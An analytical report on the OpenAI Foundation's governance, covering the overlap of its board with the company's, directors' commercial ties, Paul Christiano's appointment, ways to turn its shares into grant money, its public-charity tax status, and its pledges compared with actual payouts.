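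Elon Musk came closest to getting a court to judge the conversion. His federal lawsuit was already under way when the California attorney general's office refused him "relator status", meaning permission to sue in the state's name. OpenAI told the judge in that case about the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's bid for OpenAI, according to the Reuters report *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office stayed involved as the overseer of nonprofits, so refusing to back Musk did not mean it endorsed OpenAI's plan.

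Musk went ahead with his own claims, seeking to remove Altman and undo the conversion, but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). The court never decided whether the conversion was lawful, though people sometimes cite the verdict as proof that it was. A successful appeal on timing would only return that question to the trial court.

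The result does not bind the attorneys general either, since neither was a party. California's charities statute gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of case, and in paragraph 28 of the memorandum the office "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". But to challenge the conversion itself, Bonta would first have to explain why his promise not to object no longer applied. He would not have to do that in a case about how the Foundation's directors have behaved since October 2025.

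## Finding out who decides

Most of the conditions set by the attorneys general work only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use their powers against the company. A reader can judge how likely that is by checking whether each person who helps run the Foundation votes on the company's board, used to work for the company, or stands to gain or lose money from its decisions.

The list needs a date, because the Foundation's board has grown from eight members to 11 since June 2026. It should rely on the Foundation's own announcements where possible, since news reports sometimes confuse directors with observers, who attend board meetings but can't vote. For example, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the Foundation, he joined only its board and is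 an observer on the company's. If Axios had been right, the appointment would not have counted toward the deadline for separating the boards.

### The directors and managers in December 2026

The commercial ties in the first table come mostly from Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit of the deal's first year by some of its critics, and from the *Report Card*. "None listed" means that the audit named no tie, though one may exist.

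| Director | Vote on the company's board | Main role or background | Known financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Yes (chairs both boards) | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive | No OpenAI shares, but more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora | Quora is a major OpenAI customer; he also has shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier |
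| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Former head of the Gates Foundation | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Former head of the National Security Agency | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony | None listed |
| David Vélez | Yes | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
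| Robin Vince | Yes | Chief executive of BNY, a financial services company | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | No (observer) | Carnegie Mellon professor; chairs the Safety and Security Committee | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No (observer) | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; advises a US government AI center | Says he has no OpenAI shares |

The senior staff include both insiders and outsiders, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

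| Manager | Job at the Foundation | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI resilience | OpenAI, which he cofounded |
| Anna Makanju | Head of AI for civil society and philanthropy | OpenAI, where she was vice president of global impact |
| Jacob Trefethen | Head of life sciences and curing diseases | Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker |
| Robert Kaiden | Chief financial officer | Deloitte, Twitter and Inspirato |
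| Jeff Arnold | Director of operations | An early OpenAI employee, later at Oracle and Dropbox |
| Nobody yet | Executive director | – |

The OpenAI Foundation announced its search for an executive director in March 2026. The job was still open when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and the headlines on the foundation's news page in early November did not mention an appointment. Until someone takes the job, the program heads presumably report directly to the board.

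The profiles don't say whether Zaremba or Makanju still own OpenAI shares. Zaremba is a cofounder, so any holding of his could be very large. It would also matter most in his case, because his AI resilience program pays for work on model safety that could expose faults in OpenAI's products. He has publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models, which suggests he is somewhat willing to see such faults exposed. Trefethen, who directed more than $500 million in science and health grants before joining the Foundation, is the most obviously independent of OpenAI among the three program heads.

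Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also vote on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the support of four of the nine to form a majority. For directors without a company vote to hold a majority on their own, the Foundation would have to appoint eight more of them or remove four of its current directors from the company's board. Under the Foundation's early bylaws, its board also elected its own members. If it still does, the nine control who succeeds them at the Foundation as well as who sits on the company's board.

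### What the commercial ties amount to

In June, OpenAI's structure page described every director except Altman as independent. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but lets that board decide whether an outside relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Eight of the company's nine directors count as independent if only managers are ruled out. If any commercial tie rules a director out, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman qualify, two short of a majority.

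Not For Private Gain rates this condition "potentially noncompliant". That seems harsh, because the memorandum gave the decision to the company's board. The group has a stronger case for asking OpenAI to publish which directors it counts as independent and why. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed who sits on the three committees that the memorandum reserves for independent directors.

The ties vary a lot in importance. BNY is a huge financial company, so its OpenAI contract probably makes little difference to Vince's fortunes. Taylor's company depends on OpenAI's models for its product, so he has a personal interest in what they cost and who can use them. Ogunlesi's firm gains when AI companies need more data centers.

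Altman's interests are the largest. He owns no OpenAI shares, but he has a financial conflict through his stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts that stake at about $1.7 billion. If a contract raised Helion's value by 10 percent, Altman would gain about $170 million, even if OpenAI had overpaid for the power. In that case the Foundation and OpenAI's other shareholders would both want Altman excluded from the decision. A committee of the US House of Representatives is investigating his dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to look at them before OpenAI lists its shares.

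A prospectus for that listing should show how many shares each company director owns. It might not cover Kolter, Christiano or the Foundation's staff, so the Foundation would have to disclose their holdings itself.

### Did the Foundation meet the October deadline?

The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the states' deadline for a second director with no seat on the company's board. With Kolter and Christiano, the Foundation has the two such directors that the Delaware Department of Justice required.

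California's condition is harder to judge because it requires a "current" director. If that means a director in office when the parties signed, one of the seven who then sat on both boards had to give up their company seat, and none did. OpenAI promised on its structure page that a second director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which supports this strict reading. Christiano would not count under it because he never had a company seat.

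But "current" can also mean in office when the year ran out, as Christiano was. This reading has the advantage of making the two states' conditions match. Just before the appointment, even Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to do no more than name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The Foundation therefore probably met California's condition too, though the wording is open to dispute.

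The strict reading would have made little difference to the overlap between the two boards. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors (88 percent) also sat on the company's board. The figure is now nine of 11 (82 percent), because Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. If an existing director had left the company's board in September and Christiano had not joined, it would have been eight of 10 (80 percent).

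Christiano is arguably a better choice than any of the seven would have been. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain asked for a new, independent director with expertise in the safety decisions that the Foundation can veto, which is his field. The July appointments fit the company's needs more closely than the charity's. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked them to a possible stock market debut in 2027. They could still help the charity, because the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in one company and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. The OpenAI Foundation also cited both men's experience in philanthropy.

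### Control does not shrink with the stake

The power to appoint the company's directors belongs to the Class N shares, so the Foundation would still choose all of them even if its economic stake fell to 5 percent. Dilution only makes it a little easier for other shareholders to use their limited power to remove directors.

A fall in the Foundation's percentage stake is therefore poor evidence that it is losing control. A change to the Class N rights would be much better evidence, and could come with the planned listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the safety committee's contractual powers, will remain in place after the listing.

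Class N shares protect whoever controls the Foundation's board, regardless of their aims. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if most of the directors put the company first, the shares would mainly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. In that case, investors could not easily remove managers who were failing them, and the public would still lack a board that put the mission first.

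### Decisions that divide the two roles

A director who sits on both boards owes duties to a charity and to a company with outside investors. The two organizations' interests often align, but they might differ in the cases below, which are the ones to look for in minutes and announcements. The dollar figures use the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and a Foundation stake of 22.3 percent.

Suppose the Foundation wants to sell $10 billion of its shares to pay for grants and reduce its risk. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If news of the sale lowered the share price by 5 percent, the other shareholders would lose about $33 billion on paper, and the Foundation's remaining shares would lose about $9 billion. A director thinking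 only of the Foundation might accept that loss, because a crash could cost it far more. But the same person, as a company director, has good reason to ask the Foundation to wait until after the listing.

Issuing new shares does little harm to the Foundation as long as investors pay full price. If the company raised $50 billion at 20 percent below what its shares were worth, the Foundation would lose about $2.6 billion. But other existing shareholders would lose in the same proportion, so the company's directors would also have a reason to refuse such a sale.

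The conflict is greater when someone receives shares for free. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, but according to Not For Private Gain it has not explained whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation would lose $9.5 billion. If the Foundation gave the whole 5 percent from its own stake, it would lose $42.6 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing. Directors loyal to the charity should reject the second option unless the charity got something very valuable in return. That option would probably need the approval of the charity's 11 directors, nine of whom also answer to the other shareholders.

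Free services raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the safety committee asks for 20 company researchers for six months to test a model that the company hopes to release in three months. If the company refuses, the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs. On paper, the nine shared directors have no conflict, because the company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission on safety issues. They would have a conflict if the Foundation asked for engineers to build software for charities, because that would slow work on the company's products without raising a safety issue.

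Replacing the chief executive is the hardest case. The company's board would normally decide, and if it refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. But Altman has a vote on the Foundation's board, and most of the others whose votes would be needed work with him at the company. D'Angelo is the only one of them who was on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, a decision that was quickly reversed.

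The Foundation could give decisions like these to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, much as it gives safety decisions to the Safety and Security Committee. It could also hire lawyers who do no work for the company. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel, and no answer appears to be public. The memorandum's remedy is much milder. It requires shared directors to attend annual training on their separate duties, run by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

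### The argument over shared directors

OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The Foundation and the company have the same mission, so in principle separate boards would disagree only about how to achieve it. Shared directors also routinely see the company's budgets, contracts and safety reports. In an emergency, two rival boards could lose time arguing over who was in charge.

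The point about information is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could give all the Foundation's directors the access Kolter has. He has no vote on the company's board, but he is allowed to attend all its meetings and those of its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly get. The worry about rival boards is more serious, though a charity that never disagrees with the company it controls adds little oversight.

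Critics question whether the Foundation is independent. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently" in support of its mission. It is legally separate, but that doesn't settle whether it makes its decisions independently, which is what the critics dispute.

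The coalition's preferred model is the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers. When Blue Cross of California stopped being a nonprofit, its charitable assets went to independent foundations, and CalMatters reported that the coalition wanted the same for OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that independent governance was one of the principles those conversions established.

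This is a good comparison for grants, because an independent foundation could pay for research that embarrasses OpenAI without asking anyone who works there. It fits safety oversight less well, because a charity that took the shares and left the company alone could not stop a dangerous release. The Foundation could get most of the independence and keep most of the oversight by holding on to its Class N shares and filling its own board mainly with people who have no vote at the company. It would lose some speed and convenience, but it would not need a new deal with investors.

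### Why Christiano joined, and who objected

Christiano explained his decision in a public post. He wrote that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. But he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it responded well, and that he could help the safety committee push it to do so. He said he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

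Some of Christiano's colleagues in AI safety were dismayed by his appointment. One researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity. He read the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and resigned from a research community in which Christiano was influential. Others worried that the public would lose an independent voice, because a director has to choose his words carefully. A defender replied that Christiano's post was starker than his earlier writing, which is true at least of its forecast.

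A more specific objection concerned the standard exit agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He had not discussed this publicly before. One commenter thought it made him less likely to blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable. The *Report Card* was more suspicious of OpenAI than of Christiano, and thought the timing, after the Hugging Face attack, looked like public relations.

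Christiano also keeps his post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. That keeps his new role from influencing the government's work, but it also takes one of the center's experts off model testing.

Christiano's appointment is evidence that the Foundation was willing to appoint someone who thinks OpenAI's safety efforts fall short. It is weaker evidence about who decides, because he has one vote of 11. He may have more influence on the safety committee. The Foundation and Inside Philanthropy name four of its members (Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo and Nakasone), two of whom have no vote at the company.

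### What would show independence

The best evidence of who decides would be a record of the Foundation refusing the company something it wanted that was worth a lot of money. There is now some evidence of the kind that Weissman of Public Citizen found missing in October 2025. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not pushed back.

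Kolter's testimony, given under oath, is the clearest public sign that the Foundation's powers have affected the company. How much it shows depends on what the delays cost, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year by 5 percent, a month's delay would cost about $200 million in sales and a two-day delay about $14 million. Requiring the month's delay would be much stronger evidence of the Foundation's independence. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked for little.

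A small number of refusals would not prove that the company runs the Foundation, because a company that expects a refusal may change its plans before asking. Minutes would help distinguish these cases if they recorded what the company first proposed, what the Foundation's directors changed, and who left the room. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require such records at the time of each important safety decision. Those records would be more reliable than explanations written after an accident.

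Staffing is easier to observe. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation has since advertised more than 20 jobs, but the ones it highlighted concern grants, recruitment and program management. Taylor testified in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. Still, hiring a few full-time safety experts who reported only to Kolter would convincingly answer the critics.

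Grants to critics are weaker evidence, because they cost the company very little. The Foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, without special limits on its advocacy, and PICO said it would stay in the coalition. This counts in the Foundation's favor, but a grant for research that delayed an OpenAI product would be stronger evidence, as would an executive director from outside the company with the authority to approve such a grant.

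## Turning shares into money that can be given away

The Foundation needs cash to make grants, and a charity can own a large part of a valuable company while having little cash. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business that investors valued at $157 billion but had $14.1 million in the bank, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. The company paid it no dividends and gave it no money in 2024. The nonprofit took in $687,000 of investment income and $4,433 in donations, gave away $7.6 million, and ended the year about $7 million poorer.

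The shares it received in 2025 are worth far more, but they can't pay a grantee's salaries until somebody buys them.

### Where the cash for recent grants came from

The $14 million could not have covered the Foundation's later giving. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

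Neither TMTPost nor the New York Times passage on Slashdot gives the source of that cash. The most likely sources are a payment from the company and a small sale of shares. A payment seems slightly more likely, because the company had just raised a lot of money and in 2024 was already providing the charity with services and shared facilities and reimbursing some of its expenses. But a sale would have been easy to miss, because at the March 2026 price, $300 million is only 0.16 percent of the Foundation's stake, or about 4 million of the 2.6 billion shares in the running example.

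The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 should show where that year's money came from, because the Foundation must report separately any gifts and dividends from related companies, assets sold to them, and gains from selling securities. The filing for 2026, when the much larger payments began, probably won't appear until late 2027, since Altman signed the 2024 return in mid-November 2025.

### Seven ways to raise the money

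| Route | Known use | Main limit | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling to private investors | Thrive Capital was selling some of its OpenAI shares in August 2026 | Few buyers are large enough | The Foundation's board, and probably the company |
| Joining a buyback | OpenAI bought $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026 | The company needs its cash | Both boards |
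| Selling at or after a listing | None yet | Lock-up, and the effect on the price | The Foundation's board, and the banks at first |
| Borrowing against shares | No loans at the end of 2024 | Interest and demands for more collateral | The Foundation's board and the lender |
| Dividends | None in 2024 | The company loses money | The company's board |
| Giving shares to grantees | None in 2024, when all grants were in cash | Grantees can't easily sell them | The Foundation's board, and probably the company |
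| Cash from the company | No gifts in 2024 | Other shareholders bear most of the cost | The company's board |

An investor can sell shares before a listing, as Thrive has done. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*, Thrive first backed OpenAI in 2022 at a $29 billion valuation, and most of its gains were still unrealized when it began to sell. The Foundation would need far more buyers. Each year it would have to raise $8 billion, about two-thirds of what all the investors outside the big three put into the March round. Private companies also commonly keep the right to approve the buyer or to buy the shares first.

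If OpenAI bought back the shares, the Foundation would not have to look for buyers, but nine directors would be on the boards of both the buyer and the seller. The price would be another decision to leave to Kolter and Christiano, with help from an outside appraiser. The California memorandum would not require notice of the sale.

Dividends are an inefficient way to fund the Foundation. A dividend on ordinary shares is divided among all stockholders in proportion to their holdings, so with a 22.3 percent stake, the Foundation would receive $1 billion only if OpenAI paid out about $4.5 billion. ABC News reported that OpenAI was losing money when it filed for a listing in June, so for now any dividend would come from money raised from investors.

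A gift from the company would be the Foundation's cheapest source of money to give away. If OpenAI Group gave it $1 billion, the company would be worth about $1 billion less, and other shareholders would bear $777 million of that loss. Raising the same amount by selling shares would cost the Foundation the full $1 billion. But the company's directors would have to justify the gift to investors, perhaps as part of its public benefit purpose. If the Foundation depended on such gifts, it would also be in a weak position to overrule the company, which could stop paying.

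Borrowing could cover a gap of a few months before a listing, but borrowing for longer is risky. Suppose the Foundation borrowed $5 billion at 7 percent against $20 billion of its shares. It would owe $350 million a year in interest, with no regular income to pay it from. If the share price halved, the loan would go from a quarter of the collateral's value to half, and the lender could demand more shares or early repayment.

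Individual donors who give shares instead of selling them first can deduct the full market value from their taxable income and avoid tax on the gain, as UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away large amounts of stock after their companies list. The Foundation would gain no tax advantage from giving shares, because as a public charity it would ordinarily pay no tax on selling them. A clinic that received $10 million of unlisted OpenAI shares from the Foundation would have to find a buyer, and would bear the loss if the price fell before it sold them.

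### The stock-market listing

A listing would give the Foundation a public market in which to sell its shares. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the US securities regulator but had "not decided on timing yet". *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of the month the company was considering a delay to 2027 so that it could list at a valuation of $1 trillion.

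OpenAI's executives have since become more cautious. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told employees on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*). In mid-September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported, and said the company would not rush. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, linked the longer wait to growing public concern about safety. Most recently, on 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expects to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), a weaker promise than Friar's that it would be public that year.

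The delay could benefit the Foundation if it leads to a higher price. At a $1 trillion valuation, a 22.3 percent stake would be worth $223 billion instead of $190 billion. Until then, the Foundation has to rely on the other routes.

When a company goes public, existing shareholders normally sign a lock-up, a promise to the banks running the listing that they won't sell for a set period, often 180 days. If OpenAI listed on 1 June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, the Foundation could not sell its shares until late November, apart from any the banks let it include in the listing itself.

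After that, US securities rules let a controlling shareholder sell up to 1 percent of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger, on the open market in any three months. One percent of the 11.67 billion shares in the running example is 117 million shares, worth about $8.5 billion at the March price, so the rule would hardly restrict a charity that was selling to pay for grants. Insider-trading law might restrict it more, because most of the Foundation's directors know the company's unpublished results. Large shareholders with this kind of knowledge often sell on a schedule set in advance.

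A large sale also pushes the price down. A limited number of investors want the shares at the current price, so the seller has to accept less to attract others. Buyers may suspect that a shareholder who appoints the board is selling because it expects bad news. Selling slowly reduces both problems. If $3 billion of OpenAI shares were traded each day and the Foundation limited its sales to 5 percent of that, it could sell $8.4 billion in 56 trading days.

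The EyesOnOpenAI coalition argued in Fortune (2026) that investors should worry about the Foundation. It wrote that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a tax-exempt charity of this kind to go public, and that the structure brings unresolved legal questions and undisclosed conflicts. If investors agree, they will pay less for the shares, and the Foundation's stake will be worth less.

### Why the Foundation has no payout requirement

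US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. It must generally pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets a year, and it may not keep more than about 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so neither rule applies.

It qualified in 2024 by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. From 2020 to 2024 it counted $7.7 million in gifts out of $8.9 million in total support, or 86.75 percent. The rest was interest and similar income. Its tax status therefore depended on less than $9 million of income, although it had $167 billion in assets.

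Gains from selling assets don't count in the public support test, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars of shares without lowering its percentage. Interest and dividends do count, as support that did not come from the public. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, a limit of about $177,000 in 2024. The Foundation deducted nothing for gifts above the limit, so its money must have come from many smaller donors or from sources exempt from the limit, such as other publicly supported charities.

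UCLA's Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization. A charity that passes the test for that status in one year keeps it for the next year too, so the 2024 result also covers 2025.

Keeping the status for long looks harder. Nearly all the public gifts still in the calculation arrived in 2023, and they drop out of the five-year window after 2027. Until then, about $5 million of public gifts allows total support of about $15 million. That leaves room for roughly $9 million of interest and dividends from 2025 to 2027. At 4.5 percent, $200 million in the bank would earn that much in one year.

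A gift from the company would do more damage. If OpenAI Group gave the Foundation $300 million, most of it would count toward total support but not public support, and the public share would fall to about 4 percent. A more lenient test, which also looks at how a charity operates, still requires 10 percent. The form lets charities leave out "unusual" grants, but regular payments from a company the charity controls would be hard to describe that way.

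These calculations assume that the Foundation receives no new public gifts. It could raise money from governments or other publicly supported charities, whose gifts count in full, or try to qualify under another category of public charity. Otherwise, selling shares and spending the proceeds quickly is the way to fund large grants with the least risk to its status.

### What would change if it became a private foundation

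The payout rule would then apply, but perhaps not to the whole stake. It covers assets held for investment, and the Foundation could argue that it holds its OpenAI shares to carry out its mission. If the tax authorities agreed, nearly all of the required payout would disappear. That argument would be awkward, though, because Taylor has defended the stake as a source of money for philanthropy.

Losing control of OpenAI would be a bigger risk than having to pay out more. Tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation can appoint all of OpenAI's directors through its Class N shares. The tax authorities could therefore treat the Foundation as holding nearly all the votes, even if it had sold every ordinary share. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and a much larger one if it doesn't dispose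 of the excess in time.

The exceptions would not help much. One raises the limit to 35 percent when outsiders have effective control of the company. The Internal Revenue Service, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, defines effective control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether or not anyone uses it. The Foundation has that power at OpenAI. Another exception covers only holdings of up to 2 percent of both the votes and the total value.

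Private foundations also face strict limits on dealings with their directors and major donors, and pay a 1.39 percent tax on investment income and gains. On a gain of $8.4 billion, the tax would be about $117 million, which the Foundation could easily afford.

People who want the Foundation to follow the 5 percent rule sometimes suggest reclassifying it. That might lead to larger grants, but it could also force the Foundation to give up its Class N shares, which most of the attorneys general's conditions depend on. Adding a payout requirement to the conditions, or passing a new law for very large public charities, would avoid that problem. UCLA Law describes a growing debate in Congress about the oversight of tax-exempt organizations, so a new law is at least possible.

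### How far the giving is from 5 percent

Even without a legal requirement, 5 percent a year is a useful benchmark. Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion. If the Foundation gave away $1 billion in a year, its payout rate would be 0.6 percent, about an eighth of the benchmark.

| Assets counted | 5 percent a year | Payout rate of a $1 billion year |
|---|---|---|
| $140.2 billion (shares only, end of 2025) | $7.0 billion | 0.7% |
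| $167 billion (shares and warrant, end of 2025) | $8.4 billion | 0.6% |
| $190 billion (shares only, March 2026 price) | $9.5 billion | 0.5% |

The first row is arguably fairer than the second, because the Foundation can't spend the warrant. But the difference made by the choice of assets is small compared with the gap between the benchmark and what the Foundation gives.

Whether one counts approved or paid grants matters more. The $1 billion in grants reported by TMTPost was approved over eight months, a pace of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of $167 billion. But a private foundation's payout counts only money spent. If "several hundred million" means $300 million, the Foundation had paid out less than 0.2 percent of the $167 billion.

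That is not yet strong evidence that the Foundation is stingy. A private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet its payout requirement, so a payout based on 2026 assets would be due by the end of 2027. The Foundation has also had no public market for its shares. A rate below 1 percent in 2028, a year or so after a listing, would be much harder to excuse. In January 2026, the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked OpenAI what the Foundation expected to give each year relative to its assets, but had received no answer by publication.

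### Holding or selling

Taylor argues for holding the shares because of OpenAI's growth, while critics favor selling some because keeping nearly everything in one company is risky. Suppose the Foundation has $190 billion in shares and can either keep them all or sell a quarter now for $47.5 billion in cash. This example ignores interest and the sale's effect on the share price.

| What happens to the share price | Keeps all its shares | Sells a quarter first |
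|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $380 billion | $333 billion |
| Halves | $95 billion | $119 billion |
| Falls by 90 percent | $19 billion | $62 billion |

Selling costs the Foundation $47.5 billion if the price doubles and saves it about $24 billion if the price halves. If the current price fairly reflects those two outcomes, the chance of doubling is only one in three. Selling and holding are then both worth $190 billion on average, but holding carries more risk. Holding would be worth more on average if the odds were even, but the shares would then have an average gain of 25 percent, and investors who believed in those odds would already have bid the price up.

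Hoping for growth is therefore a good reason to wait only if the Foundation expects OpenAI to do better than its price implies. The Foundation's directors might have grounds to expect this, since most of them see OpenAI's private figures. Insider-trading law generally lets the Foundation hold shares because of good news, but could stop it from selling because of bad news. That strengthens the case for starting to sell on a fixed schedule before any bad news arrives.

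The last row of the table matters most to a charity. If the Foundation kept all its shares and they fell 90 percent, it would have less than the $25 billion it has pledged. If it had sold a quarter of them before the fall, it could still pay the full amount.

Another reason to sell is that some needs are urgent. A treatment that reaches patients in 2030 helps people who might not live until 2040. Spending on AI safety may be even more urgent. Christiano estimates a 15 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years. If that is anywhere near right, money that arrives in 2035 will be much less useful for preventing such a loss.

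The Foundation is new and has no executive director, so it might waste money if it tried to give away $8 billion next year. It could give slowly without keeping everything in OpenAI, by selling shares now and investing the proceeds elsewhere until it was ready to spend them.

The tax rules give the Foundation an unusual incentive to keep its OpenAI shares rather than diversify. If it put $47.5 billion into funds that paid 1.5 percent a year in dividends, it would receive about $700 million of investment income annually. That income would count in the public support test and far exceed the few million dollars of public gifts on which the Foundation's status as a public charity depends. OpenAI shares that pay no dividends don't affect the test. The Foundation could reduce the problem by looking for other investments that pay little income.

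Selling shares would also make the Foundation's budget less dependent on the company's success, so its directors could delay a model with less worry about the Foundation's grants. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's board. Losing that power is the usual reason a controlling owner refuses to sell.

The Foundation could sell some of its shares and keep the rest. At the March price, selling about 4.4 percent of them would raise $8.4 billion. If it sold that percentage every year and the share price rose by 10 percent a year, the value of its remaining stake would grow by about 5 percent a year.

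## Following the pledges to the grants

By early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced more than $25 billion in giving, approved about $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation looks much more generous if one quotes the first figure rather than the last. Some gap between the figures is normal, because charities often announce a sum before choosing recipients and then pay each grant in installments.

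The table below lists the three stages separately. Its last column shows which larger figure already includes all or part of each sum, and a dash means there is no figure to enter.

| Date | Item | Announced | Approved | Paid | Already inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants that year | – | $7.6 million | $7.6 million | – |
| July 2025 | People-First AI Fund, first round | $50 million | $40.5 million in December 2025, $9.5 million in spring 2026 | – | Mostly the 2025 total |
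| October 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion | – | – | – |
| 2025 | All grants that year | – | $41 million | Up to $41 million | – |
| March 2026 | All programs, for one year | At least $1 billion | $1 billion by early December | Several hundred million dollars | Partly the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million | Nearly final in April | – | The $1 billion and the $25 billion |
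| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | – | – | At least partly the $1 billion |
| June 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | $50 million in October | – | The $1 billion |
| 2026 | Hepatitis C | $100 million | – | – | Probably the $1 billion |
| September 2026 | Public health data | Over $125 million | Over $125 million | – | The $1 billion and the $25 billion |
| October 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | – | – | Probably the $1 billion |

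### The $25 billion pledge and the $1 billion year

When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI committed $25 billion of the Foundation's money to health research and AI resilience (ways to reduce the risks of AI). Five weeks later, the Foundation still hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

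The pledge's value depends heavily on its timetable. Spread evenly over 10 years, $25 billion comes to $2.5 billion a year, which is worth about $19.8 billion today at an interest rate of 4.5 percent. Over 25 years it comes to $1 billion a year, worth $14.8 billion, and over 50 years the value falls to $9.9 billion, though any of these schedules would keep the promise. The pledge is fixed in dollars, so it equals a smaller share of the Foundation's stake as OpenAI's value rises. It was 19 percent of the stake at closing and 13 percent at the March 2026 share price.

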